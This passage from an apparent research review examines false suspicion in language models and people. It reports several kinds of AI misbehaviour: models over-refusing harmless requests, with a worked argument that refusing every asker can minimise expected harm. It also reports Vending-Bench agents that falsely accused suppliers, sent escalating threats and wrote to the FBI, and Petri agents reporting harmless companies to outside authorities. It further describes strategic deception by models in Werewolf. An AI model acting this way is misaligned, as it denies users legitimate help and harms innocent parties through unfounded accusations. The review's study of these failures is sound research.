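No human participants read the version with the grudge, so nobody knows whether 93 per cent is too high. Gemma may attribute too little malice without a cue and too much with one. Wu and Shi also kept only the first sentence of each Gemma completion, so it may have had less room than people did to mention a second motive.

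### What the probes add

A low rating for intent to harm could mean that a model doesn't infer malice, or that it does but has been trained not to report it. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event appeared with four different stated motives, so a probe couldn't identify the motive from the event alone.

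They then applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating. They scaled both the internal reading and the rating so that 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. These are the results for a report to the compliance office.

| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
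| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's rating for intent to harm and the corresponding internal reading were both close to zero. A suspicion that was missing from Gemma's rating would have shown up as an internal reading well above it. The probe could detect malice when the story contained it, as the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings were much higher than its internal readings.

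The evidence against concealment is weaker for intent to harm than for self-interest. Wu and Shi estimate the gap between rating and internal reading at −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.06. The estimate is at the edge of its own interval, which suggests that the resampling used to calculate the interval shifts the result, so a little concealment remains possible. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way.

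Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activations by adding the average difference between its activations on texts that state an intent to harm and on texts that state duty. When they added 0.88 times this difference, Gemma's average rating for intent to harm matched people's. But its rating for self-interest also rose, and it overestimated concern for others by more than before.

These results come mainly from one story about a person many readers would admire. A model might be less charitable to a rival in a negotiation. The 200 simulated people are much less varied than 200 real people, and Wu and Shi report that the personas made little difference to the ratings. The researchers could not read the Claude models' internal activations, so the explanation based on probes applies only to Gemma.

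The comparison also doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the story never reveals why Dr Bauer acted. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes giving the same answers as people from reaching those answers by the same computation. A model could do both and still be wrong about Dr Bauer if people are too suspicious of whistleblowers.

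### Refusing harmless requests

Models can look much more suspicious when they decide whether to help someone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The request is harmless but resembles a violent one, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse it too. Researchers call this over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench are two older collections of prompts for measuring it.

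*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench and found that they refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of the harmless requests. One of them, Llama-3-8B, refused to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". But older collections of such requests may no longer reveal much about newer models, because *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models scored close to the best possible on them.

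Over-refusal is still common with spoken requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4 per cent.

A model can refuse a request without thinking badly of the user. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain chemistry question plans to misuse the answer, and helping that person would do 10,000 times as much harm as refusing an innocent one. Refusing then does less expected harm whenever the probability of misuse is above about 0.01 per cent. Here it is 0.1 per cent, so the model should refuse everyone who asks, although 99.9 per cent of them are innocent. A model may also refuse because of a fixed rule or an alarming word, without estimating anything about the user.

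When models explain a refusal, they mostly refer to the request rather than the user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by their stated reason. About 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's rules and 1 per cent said that the model was unable to help. Some refusals did comment on the user. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that someone who had asked how to injure a person might want to see a mental health professional, which was reasonable given the violent request. Counting such remarks in refusals of harmless requests would measure false suspicion more directly than the refusal rate does.

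Adding context also helps show what drives a refusal. In *AOR-Bench*, all the models refused fewer harmless requests on average when they also received a written description of the background. The description may have changed the models' assessment of the speaker, or the extra text may have made the alarming words less prominent. Adding an equally long but irrelevant description, like Wu and Shi's sentence about the armchair, would help separate these explanations.

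*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). If models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones, so some models must be better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. However, several models complied with hardly any harmful requests, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

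### Accusing innocent players in Werewolf

Researchers come closer to counting false accusations when they use games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf and Avalon. In Werewolf, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and vote to remove a suspect. The researchers know every role, so they can check each accusation.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf in groups of eight, with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. The seer secretly learns one player's role each night, and the doctor can protect one player from attack. After every statement, the speaker recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players privately recorded whether they thought it was.

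| Speaker's role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Average share of other players who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.5% |

For the three innocent roles combined, the right-hand column averages about 54 per cent, so the players hardly distinguished werewolves from everyone else. But some of this suspicion was justified, because innocent speakers called about seven in ten of their own statements deceptive. The seer, for example, has good reason to hide what it knows from the werewolves. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57 per cent before it revealed its findings and 49 per cent afterwards. The other players may have been right that it was hiding something, and wrong only if they concluded that it was a werewolf.

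The speakers' own labels are not very reliable either. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), villagers called only 0 to 7 per cent of their own statements deceptive. *WOLF* also contains a discrepancy. It reports 100 games and 7,320 statements but gives results by role for only 324 statements, which is ten games at its stated average of 32.4 statements per game.

A better method is to ask each player privately how likely each of the others is to be a werewolf. At the start, two of a villager's seven companions are werewolves, so without further evidence the correct answer is 29 per cent. A villager who accused someone at random would be wrong 71 per cent of the time, so a model's rate of false accusations means little unless it is compared with that figure.

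Researchers should also leave out players who accuse people they know to be innocent. Werewolves do this to survive, and other players may do it for other reasons. *Even More Deception* (2026) includes the private reasoning of a player who claims to be the seer and wants the village to waste its vote on an innocent player. This is strategic deception and doesn't show that the player suspects anyone.

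The villagers in *WOLF* had more reason to judge accurately. By the end of the game, their average suspicion was 52 per cent for the doctor and 54 per cent for the seer, the two players trying to protect them, but 46 per cent for werewolves. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games.

*Triadic Werewolf* adds another role, the Jester, who in most versions of the game wins by being voted out, so a Jester has a reason to look guilty without being a werewolf. The paper also reports that when DeepSeek was at least 95 per cent confident in a judgement, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. Some of these judgements may have come from werewolves, who already know which players are on their side, so researchers should report the figures for villagers separately.

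### Agents that blamed harmless parties

Agents working on long tasks have made more elaborate accusations. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language-model agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived. When it couldn't fill the machine, it concluded that the business was collapsing and declared it closed. The simulation kept charging the fee, so the agent complained of unauthorised charges and then wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It later counted $24 as stolen.

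The agent's first mistake was about a delivery, not about anyone's motives. Once it believed the business had closed, it was reasonable to question the fee, but a forgotten standing charge would still have been a much more likely explanation than a crime.

Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without sending the goods. The supplier had sent them, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. Checking again would have shown that they were there. Instead, Haiku wrote to the supplier every day with growing threats, called the supplier's response deliberately evasive and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

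Other agents made similar mistakes about deliveries without accusing anyone. Gemini 1.5 Pro quit the task, and o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly. Backlund and Petersson describe these runs to illustrate how agents fail, so the runs don't show how often agents make false accusations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a more controlled test. Petri is a tool in which one model stages a scene for another, and a judge model scores the result. In some scenes, the model being tested worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Anthropic also wrote versions with no wrongdoing. In one, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The files said this was safe, but staff wanted to keep it "under wraps" because it might look bad. Models still sometimes tried to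 report the company, though less often than when there was real wrongdoing.

Anthropic suggests that the models were partly playing a role in a story, and in stories a secret memo usually matters. If so, a model might report a company without believing that the company had done anything wrong. A model that suspected it was being tested might also reasonably assume that researchers had planted real wrongdoing for it to find.

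Models were much more likely to report wrongdoing when they were independently pursuing a goal that conflicted with it. When they were working for a user, they usually just told the user about it. They contacted outside authorities only when senior managers were clearly involved.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* found that reporting rates vary widely between model families. Its scenarios depict misconduct, so a high reporting rate is not evidence of false suspicion. To measure false suspicion, researchers need harmless versions of the same scenarios.

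Wu and Shi's results would be consistent with Anthropic's if models were charitable until a story gave them a reason to suspect someone. A secretive memo might have the same effect as Stephan's grudge. But when Anthropic added lines such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", reporting measurably increased only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. The two studies also measured different things, since Wu and Shi asked about motives and Anthropic counted actions.

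### A test with matched episodes

To test whether a model is too suspicious, a researcher needs to know the partner's intent and the strength of the evidence in each episode. The researcher could adapt the vending-machine business for this by having the agent order stock from suppliers that are simple programs. Honest suppliers would try to deliver every order, while saboteurs would try to keep the agent's machine empty, even at a loss to themselves.

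The researcher tells the agent that 10 per cent of suppliers are saboteurs, and that 90 per cent of saboteurs and 20 per cent of honest suppliers deliver late. If an order is late, the agent can ask for a tracking record. Among suppliers who deliver late, 80 per cent of the honest ones can provide a record, and 10 per cent of the saboteurs can fake one. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of sabotage at each stage.

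| What the agent knows | Correct probability of sabotage |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The order is late | 33% |
| The order is late, but the supplier provides a record | 6% |
| The order is late, and the supplier provides no record | 69% |

The researcher runs each episode twice, once with an honest supplier and once with a saboteur, keeping the product, dates and messages the same until the agent asks for the record. Until then, the agent cannot tell the versions apart, so its average estimate should be the same in both. Some honest suppliers should fail to provide a record, as the percentages require. An agent that suspects one of them has interpreted the evidence correctly, even though the supplier is honest.

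Researchers should score the agent's stated belief and its action separately. Asking an agent whether it suspects sabotage might make it more suspicious, so the researcher should copy the episode at the moment of decision. In one copy, the agent estimates the probability of sabotage, and in the other it decides what to do. Petri's auditor can already return a conversation to an earlier point, which makes this comparison practical.

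Suppose dropping an honest supplier loses the agent $20 and staying with a saboteur loses it $80. The agent should then drop any supplier whose probability of sabotage is above 20 per cent. When an order is late and the agent has no further evidence, it should drop the supplier even though the supplier is probably honest. Once the supplier provides a record, the agent should stay. If it drops the supplier anyway, the two scores help to show what went wrong.

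| Stated probability after a record | Action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Stays | None |
| 6% | Drops the supplier | Acts at too low a probability |
| 60% | Drops the supplier | Overestimates malice |
| 60% | Stays | Overestimates malice, but doesn't act on the estimate |

The probability a model states can differ from whatever drives its action, just as Gemma's ratings for duty differed from its internal readings. If the model's weights are available, the researcher can add a probe as a third measure.

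Researchers could test whether the agent confuses self-interest with harmful intent by adding a greedy supplier that delays orders when another customer offers more. The agent would then divide its probability among sabotage, greed and an innocent delay, and the researchers would have to recalculate the correct answers.

The results should report both the share of saboteurs and the share of honest suppliers that the agent dropped, with enough episodes to estimate each share precisely. If an agent drops 10 of 200 honest suppliers after they provide a record, its true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 9 per cent.

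Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, as Hu and colleagues point out in their review of theory-of-mind tests. Researchers should therefore run each episode in several wordings, some with an irrelevant detail added. Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer had acted on a Tuesday afternoon, and used only the probe readings that it barely changed. They also checked that a sentence denying an intent to harm did not lead their probe to detect one.

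The researcher should also vary the supplier's identity, which could be a person, a company, another AI agent or a copy of the agent itself, while keeping the messages the same. Since the researcher has told the agent that 10 per cent of suppliers in every group are saboteurs, the agent's estimates should not depend on the group.

A model told that it is a fraud investigator may expect more fraud than one told that it is a purchasing assistant, so the researcher should test both roles. Most episodes should be routine, with occasional oddities that mean nothing, so that the agent can't assume that every strange detail is a clue.

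## Finding the cause of false suspicion and correcting it

A test with matched episodes can show that an agent overestimates malice, but not why. Suppose two agents both put the probability of sabotage at 60 per cent when the evidence supports 6 per cent. One may have imagined an elaborate plot, while the other expected the worst before its partner did anything. Researchers who study paranoia have the same problem. To choose between explanations, they look at where suspicion appears and how it changes.

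| Explanation | What goes wrong | Where false suspicion should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning too deep for the partner | The agent takes simple behaviour for strategy | With simple partners, but no more than usual with real deceivers |
| Uncertain or rigid beliefs about others | A partner's good behaviour changes the agent's mind too little | With most partners, and for longer than the evidence justifies |
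| General fault in updating beliefs | The agent mistakes chance events for real changes | Alongside similar mistakes in tasks that involve no other people |
| Oversensitive anomaly detector | The agent treats anything unexpected as a threat | After any odd behaviour, including generosity, even if the agent cannot reason deeply |
| Learned expectation of hostility | The agent's prior is too high for its present surroundings | From the first moment, before the partner has acted |

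An agent can have more than one of these faults. A high prior, for example, does more damage in an agent that is also slow to revise its beliefs.

### Uncertainty about how others behave

*Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2020) fitted a Bayesian model to pooled ratings from 1,754 people who played the multi-round dictator game. The model assumes that each participant assigns a probability to every combination of nine levels of harmful intent and nine levels of self-interest, and updates these probabilities after every split.

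Six numbers describe each participant. Four of them give the participant's initial estimate of each motive and how uncertain that estimate is. Another sets how much the participant carries over from one partner to the next. The last is policy uncertainty, u, which is how loosely the participant thinks a partner's motives determine its actions. Leaving out a small constant, the model uses it like this:

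P(split | motives) ∝ P₀(split | motives)^(1/u)

P₀ is a standard link between motives and behaviour that is the same for everyone. A higher u weakens this link. Suppose that, when u is 1, a benign partner splits fairly 80 per cent of the time and a malicious one 20 per cent. When u is 2, these figures become 67 and 33 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability of malice if u = 1 | Probability of malice if u = 2 |
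|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| One unfair split | 50% | 33% |
| Three fair splits instead | 0.4% | 3% |

Someone with high policy uncertainty is therefore slower to accuse a partner, but also slower to clear one.

More paranoid participants had higher policy uncertainty, with a coefficient of 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.10). They were also slightly less certain about both motives at the start. Paranoia was not related to how much they carried over between partners. The paper's claim that paranoid people rely less on earlier interactions is based instead on the finding that a high initial estimate of harmful intent went with less carry-over as paranoia increased.

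Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot separate how erratic participants thought their partners were from how erratic the participants' own ratings were. Someone who moved the sliders carelessly would also appear to have high policy uncertainty. The model fitted paranoid participants slightly worse than others, so careless rating is a real possibility.

If paranoid people do expect others to behave erratically, this is difficult to reconcile with the depth explanation, because the deep receiver in the ultimatum-game simulations suspected a trick only when it assumed little noise. According to Alon and colleagues, what matters is whether a person thinks the noise is deliberate. The dictator-game model has no parameter for that belief, so it cannot settle the matter.

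In a later study, *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022) had 693 people each play 20 rounds with one partner, whose behaviour changed halfway through. Some partners split the points fairly about 80 per cent of the time for ten rounds and then became mostly unfair, while others did the reverse. More paranoid participants again gave higher ratings for harmful intent but not for self-interest. Their harmful-intent ratings also changed slightly less when the partner's behaviour changed.

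In the fitted model, paranoia was associated with a stronger initial expectation of harm and, as before, with higher policy uncertainty. In the model, paranoid participants also tended to attribute changes in a partner's behaviour to changes in self-interest, which may explain why their harmful-intent ratings changed so little. When a mean partner became fair, they were more likely to think it had become less greedy than to think it had become less malicious. The researchers had expected paranoid participants to hold on to all their beliefs about a partner, but found no association between paranoia and the parameter that measured this.

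Barnby, Raihani and Dayan (2022), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, report that people are better at predicting partners who resemble them and attribute less harmful intent to those partners. An agent could therefore seem too suspicious in general when it is too suspicious only of partners unlike itself.

### A fault that is not about people

*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether paranoid people also learn differently when nobody else is involved, which the dictator game cannot show. Participants, 32 in a laboratory and 307 online, chose repeatedly between three decks of cards. In the laboratory, the best deck won 90 per cent of the time in the first half of the task and 80 per cent in the second. The decks also swapped their chances of winning whenever a participant had chosen the best one in nine out of ten turns.

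A participant who has just won usually has good reason to stay with the same deck. Highly paranoid participants online switched decks after 12 per cent of their wins, and the others switched after 6 per cent.

Reed and colleagues explain this as an expectation that the world is unstable. Suppose there are only two decks, one that wins 90 per cent of the time and one that wins 10 per cent, and you don't know which is which. If you win, there is a 90 per cent chance that you chose the better deck. If you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the decks will swap before your next turn, the chance that your deck will still be the better one is 82 per cent, so you should stay with it. If you think the chance of a swap is 50 per cent, your deck is equally likely to be the better or the worse one next turn, and you have no reason to prefer either. A person who thought that allies could become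 enemies just as easily would have similar trouble trusting a friend.

The researchers also fitted a model with separate levels for the outcome of each turn, the value of each deck and how quickly those values change. In the laboratory and in the online version with the same design, paranoid participants expected more change and reacted more strongly to apparent changes. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people, showed a similar pattern in a comparable task. This similarity makes it less likely that the pattern depends on sophisticated reasoning about other minds. But unlike the paranoid participants, the rats also kept returning to options that had failed.

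The fitted parameters are weaker evidence than the participants' choices, where the extra switching after wins can be measured without the model. Clear differences in the parameters appeared in only one of the online experiment's four versions, the one that became harder halfway through. That version had 72 participants, 16 of them highly paranoid. When Reed and colleagues simulated choices from those participants' parameters and fitted the model again, the recovered values correlated with the originals at only 0.19 for expected change and 0.31 for sensitivity to change.

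Suthaharan, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, gave the same task a social framing by replacing the decks with three potential collaborators, who could raise or lower a participant's score. Among the 130 participants, those who were highly paranoid again switched more after a success, and the effect did not differ significantly from the one with cards. The card data came from the 72 people in the earlier study, so they do not count as a second replication. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports a larger comparison, of 831 people choosing cards and 707 choosing collaborators, in which the framing again made no difference to the beliefs inferred with the model.

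### Replies to the non-social explanation

Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis object that choosing between collaborators is more like observing people than interacting with them, because a real partner's decisions affect both players. If so, the comparison shows that the label on an option matters little, but leaves open how much other people matter.

They also question whether a card game is free of social reasoning, since a suspicious participant may think the experimenters have rigged it. Reed and colleagues accept that participants may have tried to guess the experimenters' intentions. In the social version, Suthaharan and colleagues asked participants whether the collaborators had deliberately sabotaged them. Those who believed this more strongly switched options more often after a success (correlation 0.26). The belief could have caused the switching, or switching away from good options could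 have produced bad results that looked like sabotage.

The participants in the 2022 study also played a card game in which the decks changed once, halfway through, so the researchers could compare both kinds of learning in the same people. After they adjusted for reasoning ability, age, sex and understanding of the task, paranoia no longer clearly predicted switching after wins across the whole game, but it still predicted more switching after the decks changed. Paranoid participants' choices were also noisier in general, and people with noisier choices began the dictator game with a stronger expectation of harm from their partner. That correlation was only 0.16, so each measure accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

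Other studies have found signs of both a general and a social problem. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* used a test called Kamin blocking. Once people know that one cue predicts an outcome, they normally learn little about a redundant cue shown with it. More paranoid participants learned too much about the redundant cue and too little about an ordinary one, which points to a broad difficulty with learning. People with other delusion-like beliefs made only the first error. By contrast, *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes a task in which patients with schizophrenia had to combine the value of cards with the direction of someone's gaze. They performed worse overall and relied more on the gaze than on the cards.

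A general fault in updating beliefs probably contributes to paranoia, but it does not explain why people suspect malice in particular, since in an unstable world others are as likely to turn friendly as hostile. If paranoid people simply updated all their beliefs badly, their ratings of greed in the dictator games should have been distorted along with their ratings of harmful intent, but the greed ratings mostly were not.

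### An experiment to test depth

None of these studies measured how deeply participants reasoned about a partner. Alon and colleagues proposed an experiment to measure this. Participants would play the ultimatum game with computer partners programmed to reason at depths from DoM(-1) to DoM(2), in separate games of at least 12 rounds. Researchers would estimate each participant's depth by fitting models to their play.

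Alon and colleagues expect most people to adjust to their partner, citing related work such as Bürgi, Aydogan and colleagues' *A neural fingerprint of adaptive mentalization* (2024). They predict that more paranoid participants will reason roughly one level too deeply with simple partners, using DoM(1) against a DoM(-1) partner and DoM(2) against a DoM(0) partner. They expect patients with persecutory delusions to do this more often and to adjust more slowly, if at all. They also expect drugs that block D2 and D3 dopamine receptors to reduce the tendency.

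But paranoid participants should do as well as anyone else with a deceptive DoM(1) sender, because deep reasoning is appropriate there. This prediction distinguishes the depth explanation from its rivals. A general learning fault should make people do worse with every kind of partner, and a strong expectation of hostility should make them distrust all partners from the start.

The threshold sender could also be used to test this theory of paranoia. If people mistake it for a random sender, as the deep receiver does, the most paranoid participants should comply with it too much. Few other theories of paranoia would predict this.

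The fitted depths will be hard to interpret from acceptances and refusals alone. A participant may refuse a low offer to pressure a calculating sender or because the offer seems unfair, so the fitted model would need to include a dislike of inequality. Researchers could also ask participants after each round whether they think the sender is random, responding to them or trying to mislead them. The existing simulations contain no DoM(0) or DoM(2) senders, so researchers would have to build them.

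Alon and colleagues also predict that paranoid people start reasoning deeply sooner and stop later. To test this, researchers need separate measures of how deeply a person reasons and how quickly they adjust that depth. The rock-paper-scissors model in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* provides both.

### Anomalies and past experience

An oversensitive anomaly detector should also react to unexpected kindness. Researchers could test this by adding a dictator who surprises participants by giving away the whole sum. If paranoid participants rated this dictator as more malicious than one who split the money evenly, that would support the anomaly explanation, since selfish or spiteful people wouldn't normally be so generous. Deep reasoning could produce the same rating if participants saw the gift as bait, so the researchers should also ask what they thought the dictator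 was planning. Participants relying on an anomaly detector should feel uneasy but be unable to describe a plan.

A learned expectation of hostility should be present before the partner does anything. The 2022 study found a stronger initial expectation of harm, which fits this, but the fitted value does not show where the expectation came from. Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis predict that patients who experienced trauma in childhood will have higher and less flexible expectations of harm. Brief bad treatment does not seem to be enough to create this expectation, since meeting an unfair partner first made people less suspicious in the multi-round dictator game.

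Wider circumstances may matter more. Suthaharan and colleagues found that self-rated paranoia in the United States rose between January 2020 and the end of the first pandemic lockdowns. They surveyed different people at each stage, so the result does not show that individuals learned to expect hostility. Highly paranoid participants switched choices more often than others before and after the lockdown, but not during it, which suggests their style of learning was not fixed.

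If a learned expectation was accurate where the agent acquired it, the mistake is applying it elsewhere. For example, an artificial agent trained in a market full of cheats could have a reasonable prior for that market but make false accusations in an honest one.

### Diagnosing an artificial agent

A builder can change an artificial agent in ways nobody could change a person, which should make the cause of its suspicion easier to find. The procedure below is an inference from the explanations above. The human studies did not test it on artificial agents, but the simulations support parts of it.

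The builder should start by comparing the agent's belief with the correct probability. If the belief is right and the agent still acts against its partner, the problem is the decision threshold. If the belief is wrong, the builder should check what the agent believed before its partner's first move. If that estimate was already high, the prior is too high, and the builder should set it from the base rate in the agent's current environment.

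If the agent becomes too suspicious only later, the builder can rerun the same episodes with one change at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if false alarms fall | Correction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's depth | It reads strategy into simple behaviour | Let it consider partners at several depths | Simulations, but with few kinds of partner |
| Add benign types | It lacks the innocent explanation | Keep the types that real partners match | Inference from how Bayesian agents work |
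| Raise the assumed noise | It takes slips for deliberate acts | Estimate the slip rate from partners known to be benign | Simulations at a few noise levels |
| Reset the history | It carries old suspicion forward | Let old evidence fade and allow it to reconsider excluded types | Inference |
| Use a scripted partner that never retaliates | Its own suspicion provokes its partners | Use milder responses and forgive more | Inference from models of feuds |

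Limiting depth can remove false alarms simply because it removes deceivers from the agent's list of types. The builder should therefore also run the agent at its original depth with a lower prior for deceivers. In the toy example with the mimic, lowering the prior was enough to prevent serious suspicion. If it works as well as limiting depth, the original prior probably caused the false alarms.

Resetting the agent's history can help find the cause of false suspicion even if the suspicion returns. If the agent soon becomes suspicious of the same innocent partner again, it is misreading new evidence. If the suspicion doesn't return, an unlucky run of events may have caused it, or the agent may be unable to readmit a type it has ruled out, as with the ℵ-IPOMDP. The builder should clear the agent's memory of this partner and its memory of earlier partners in separate tests, because only the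 second test would reveal suspicion learned from earlier partners.

The scripted partner should repeat a recorded series of harmless moves whatever the agent does. If the agent still becomes suspicious, its partners' reactions to it cannot be the whole cause. The builder can then present the same series as the output of a random-number generator and ask the agent to predict what comes next. An agent that keeps seeing changes where there are none probably has a general fault in how it updates its beliefs, and adding benign types of partner will not repair it. The correction would be to lower the rate of change it expects in its surroundings.

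To check whether a detector is oversensitive, the builder can have a benign partner do something unusual but helpful. If this sets off an alarm, the builder should either make the detector respond only to unexpected losses or have its alarms lead to further investigation instead of punishment.

Sometimes no single change helps because two faults produce the same false alarm. An agent might need both a new benign type and a higher noise estimate to recognise a partner who misunderstood the rules and also presses the wrong button. Five changes make ten pairs, so testing every pair is practical if each episode is short.

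With a language-model agent, the builder usually has to make these changes through instructions, and an instruction may alter more than the builder intends. For example, the vending-machine agent wrongly accused its supplier, and a builder could tell it that deliveries sometimes arrive after the first check. If the accusations stopped, the agent might have needed that innocent explanation, or the sentence might just have drawn its attention to the stock. As controls, the builder could try an equally long sentence about something irrelevant and an instruction to check the stock again. A test of depth based on instructions is especially uncertain, because a language model told not to think about what its partner believes may still do so.

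### Checking that misses have not risen

Any change that makes an agent less willing to accuse will reduce false alarms. To check whether a correction also makes the agent better at telling malicious partners from harmless ones, the builder needs to test it on both groups and compare d′, which measures that ability, before and after the correction. Illustrative results for two corrections follow.

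| Version of the agent | False alarms | Misses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Higher assumed noise | 15% | 22% | 1.81 |
| Extra benign type | 15% | 11% | 2.26 |

Both corrections halve the false alarms, but only the extra type improves the agent's judgement. Raising the assumed noise moves the agent's criterion, so it also misses more malicious partners. That change may still be worthwhile if malicious partners are rare. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and 1 per cent of 10,000 partners are malicious. The higher noise setting then prevents 1,485 false alarms and adds 12 misses, which do as much harm as 600 false alarms. If 20 per cent of partners are malicious, it prevents 1,200 false alarms and adds 240 misses, which do as much harm as 12,000 false alarms.

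The test should include malicious partners who could exploit the correction. If the builder added a type for partners who misunderstand the rules, the test should include a saboteur who pretends to misunderstand them. If the builder raised the noise setting, it should include saboteurs who disguise attacks as slips, and if the builder made the agent's memory fade, it should include deceivers who wait until the agent has forgotten. If the builder limited the agent's depth, it should include deceivers that the original agent could see through.

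These deceivers must also be able to plan against the corrected agent, because testing with recordings of deceivers that tried to fool the old version may underestimate how often new deceivers would succeed.

A rise in misses is easy to overlook in a small test. With 200 malicious episodes for each version and a miss rate of about 10 per cent, the measured difference between the versions is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. With 2,000 episodes, the uncertainty is about 2 points. Running both versions on the same episodes usually reduces the uncertainty further. A correction chosen for its results on one set of partners may do worse on others, so the builder should also keep some partners out of the diagnosis and use them only for the final check.
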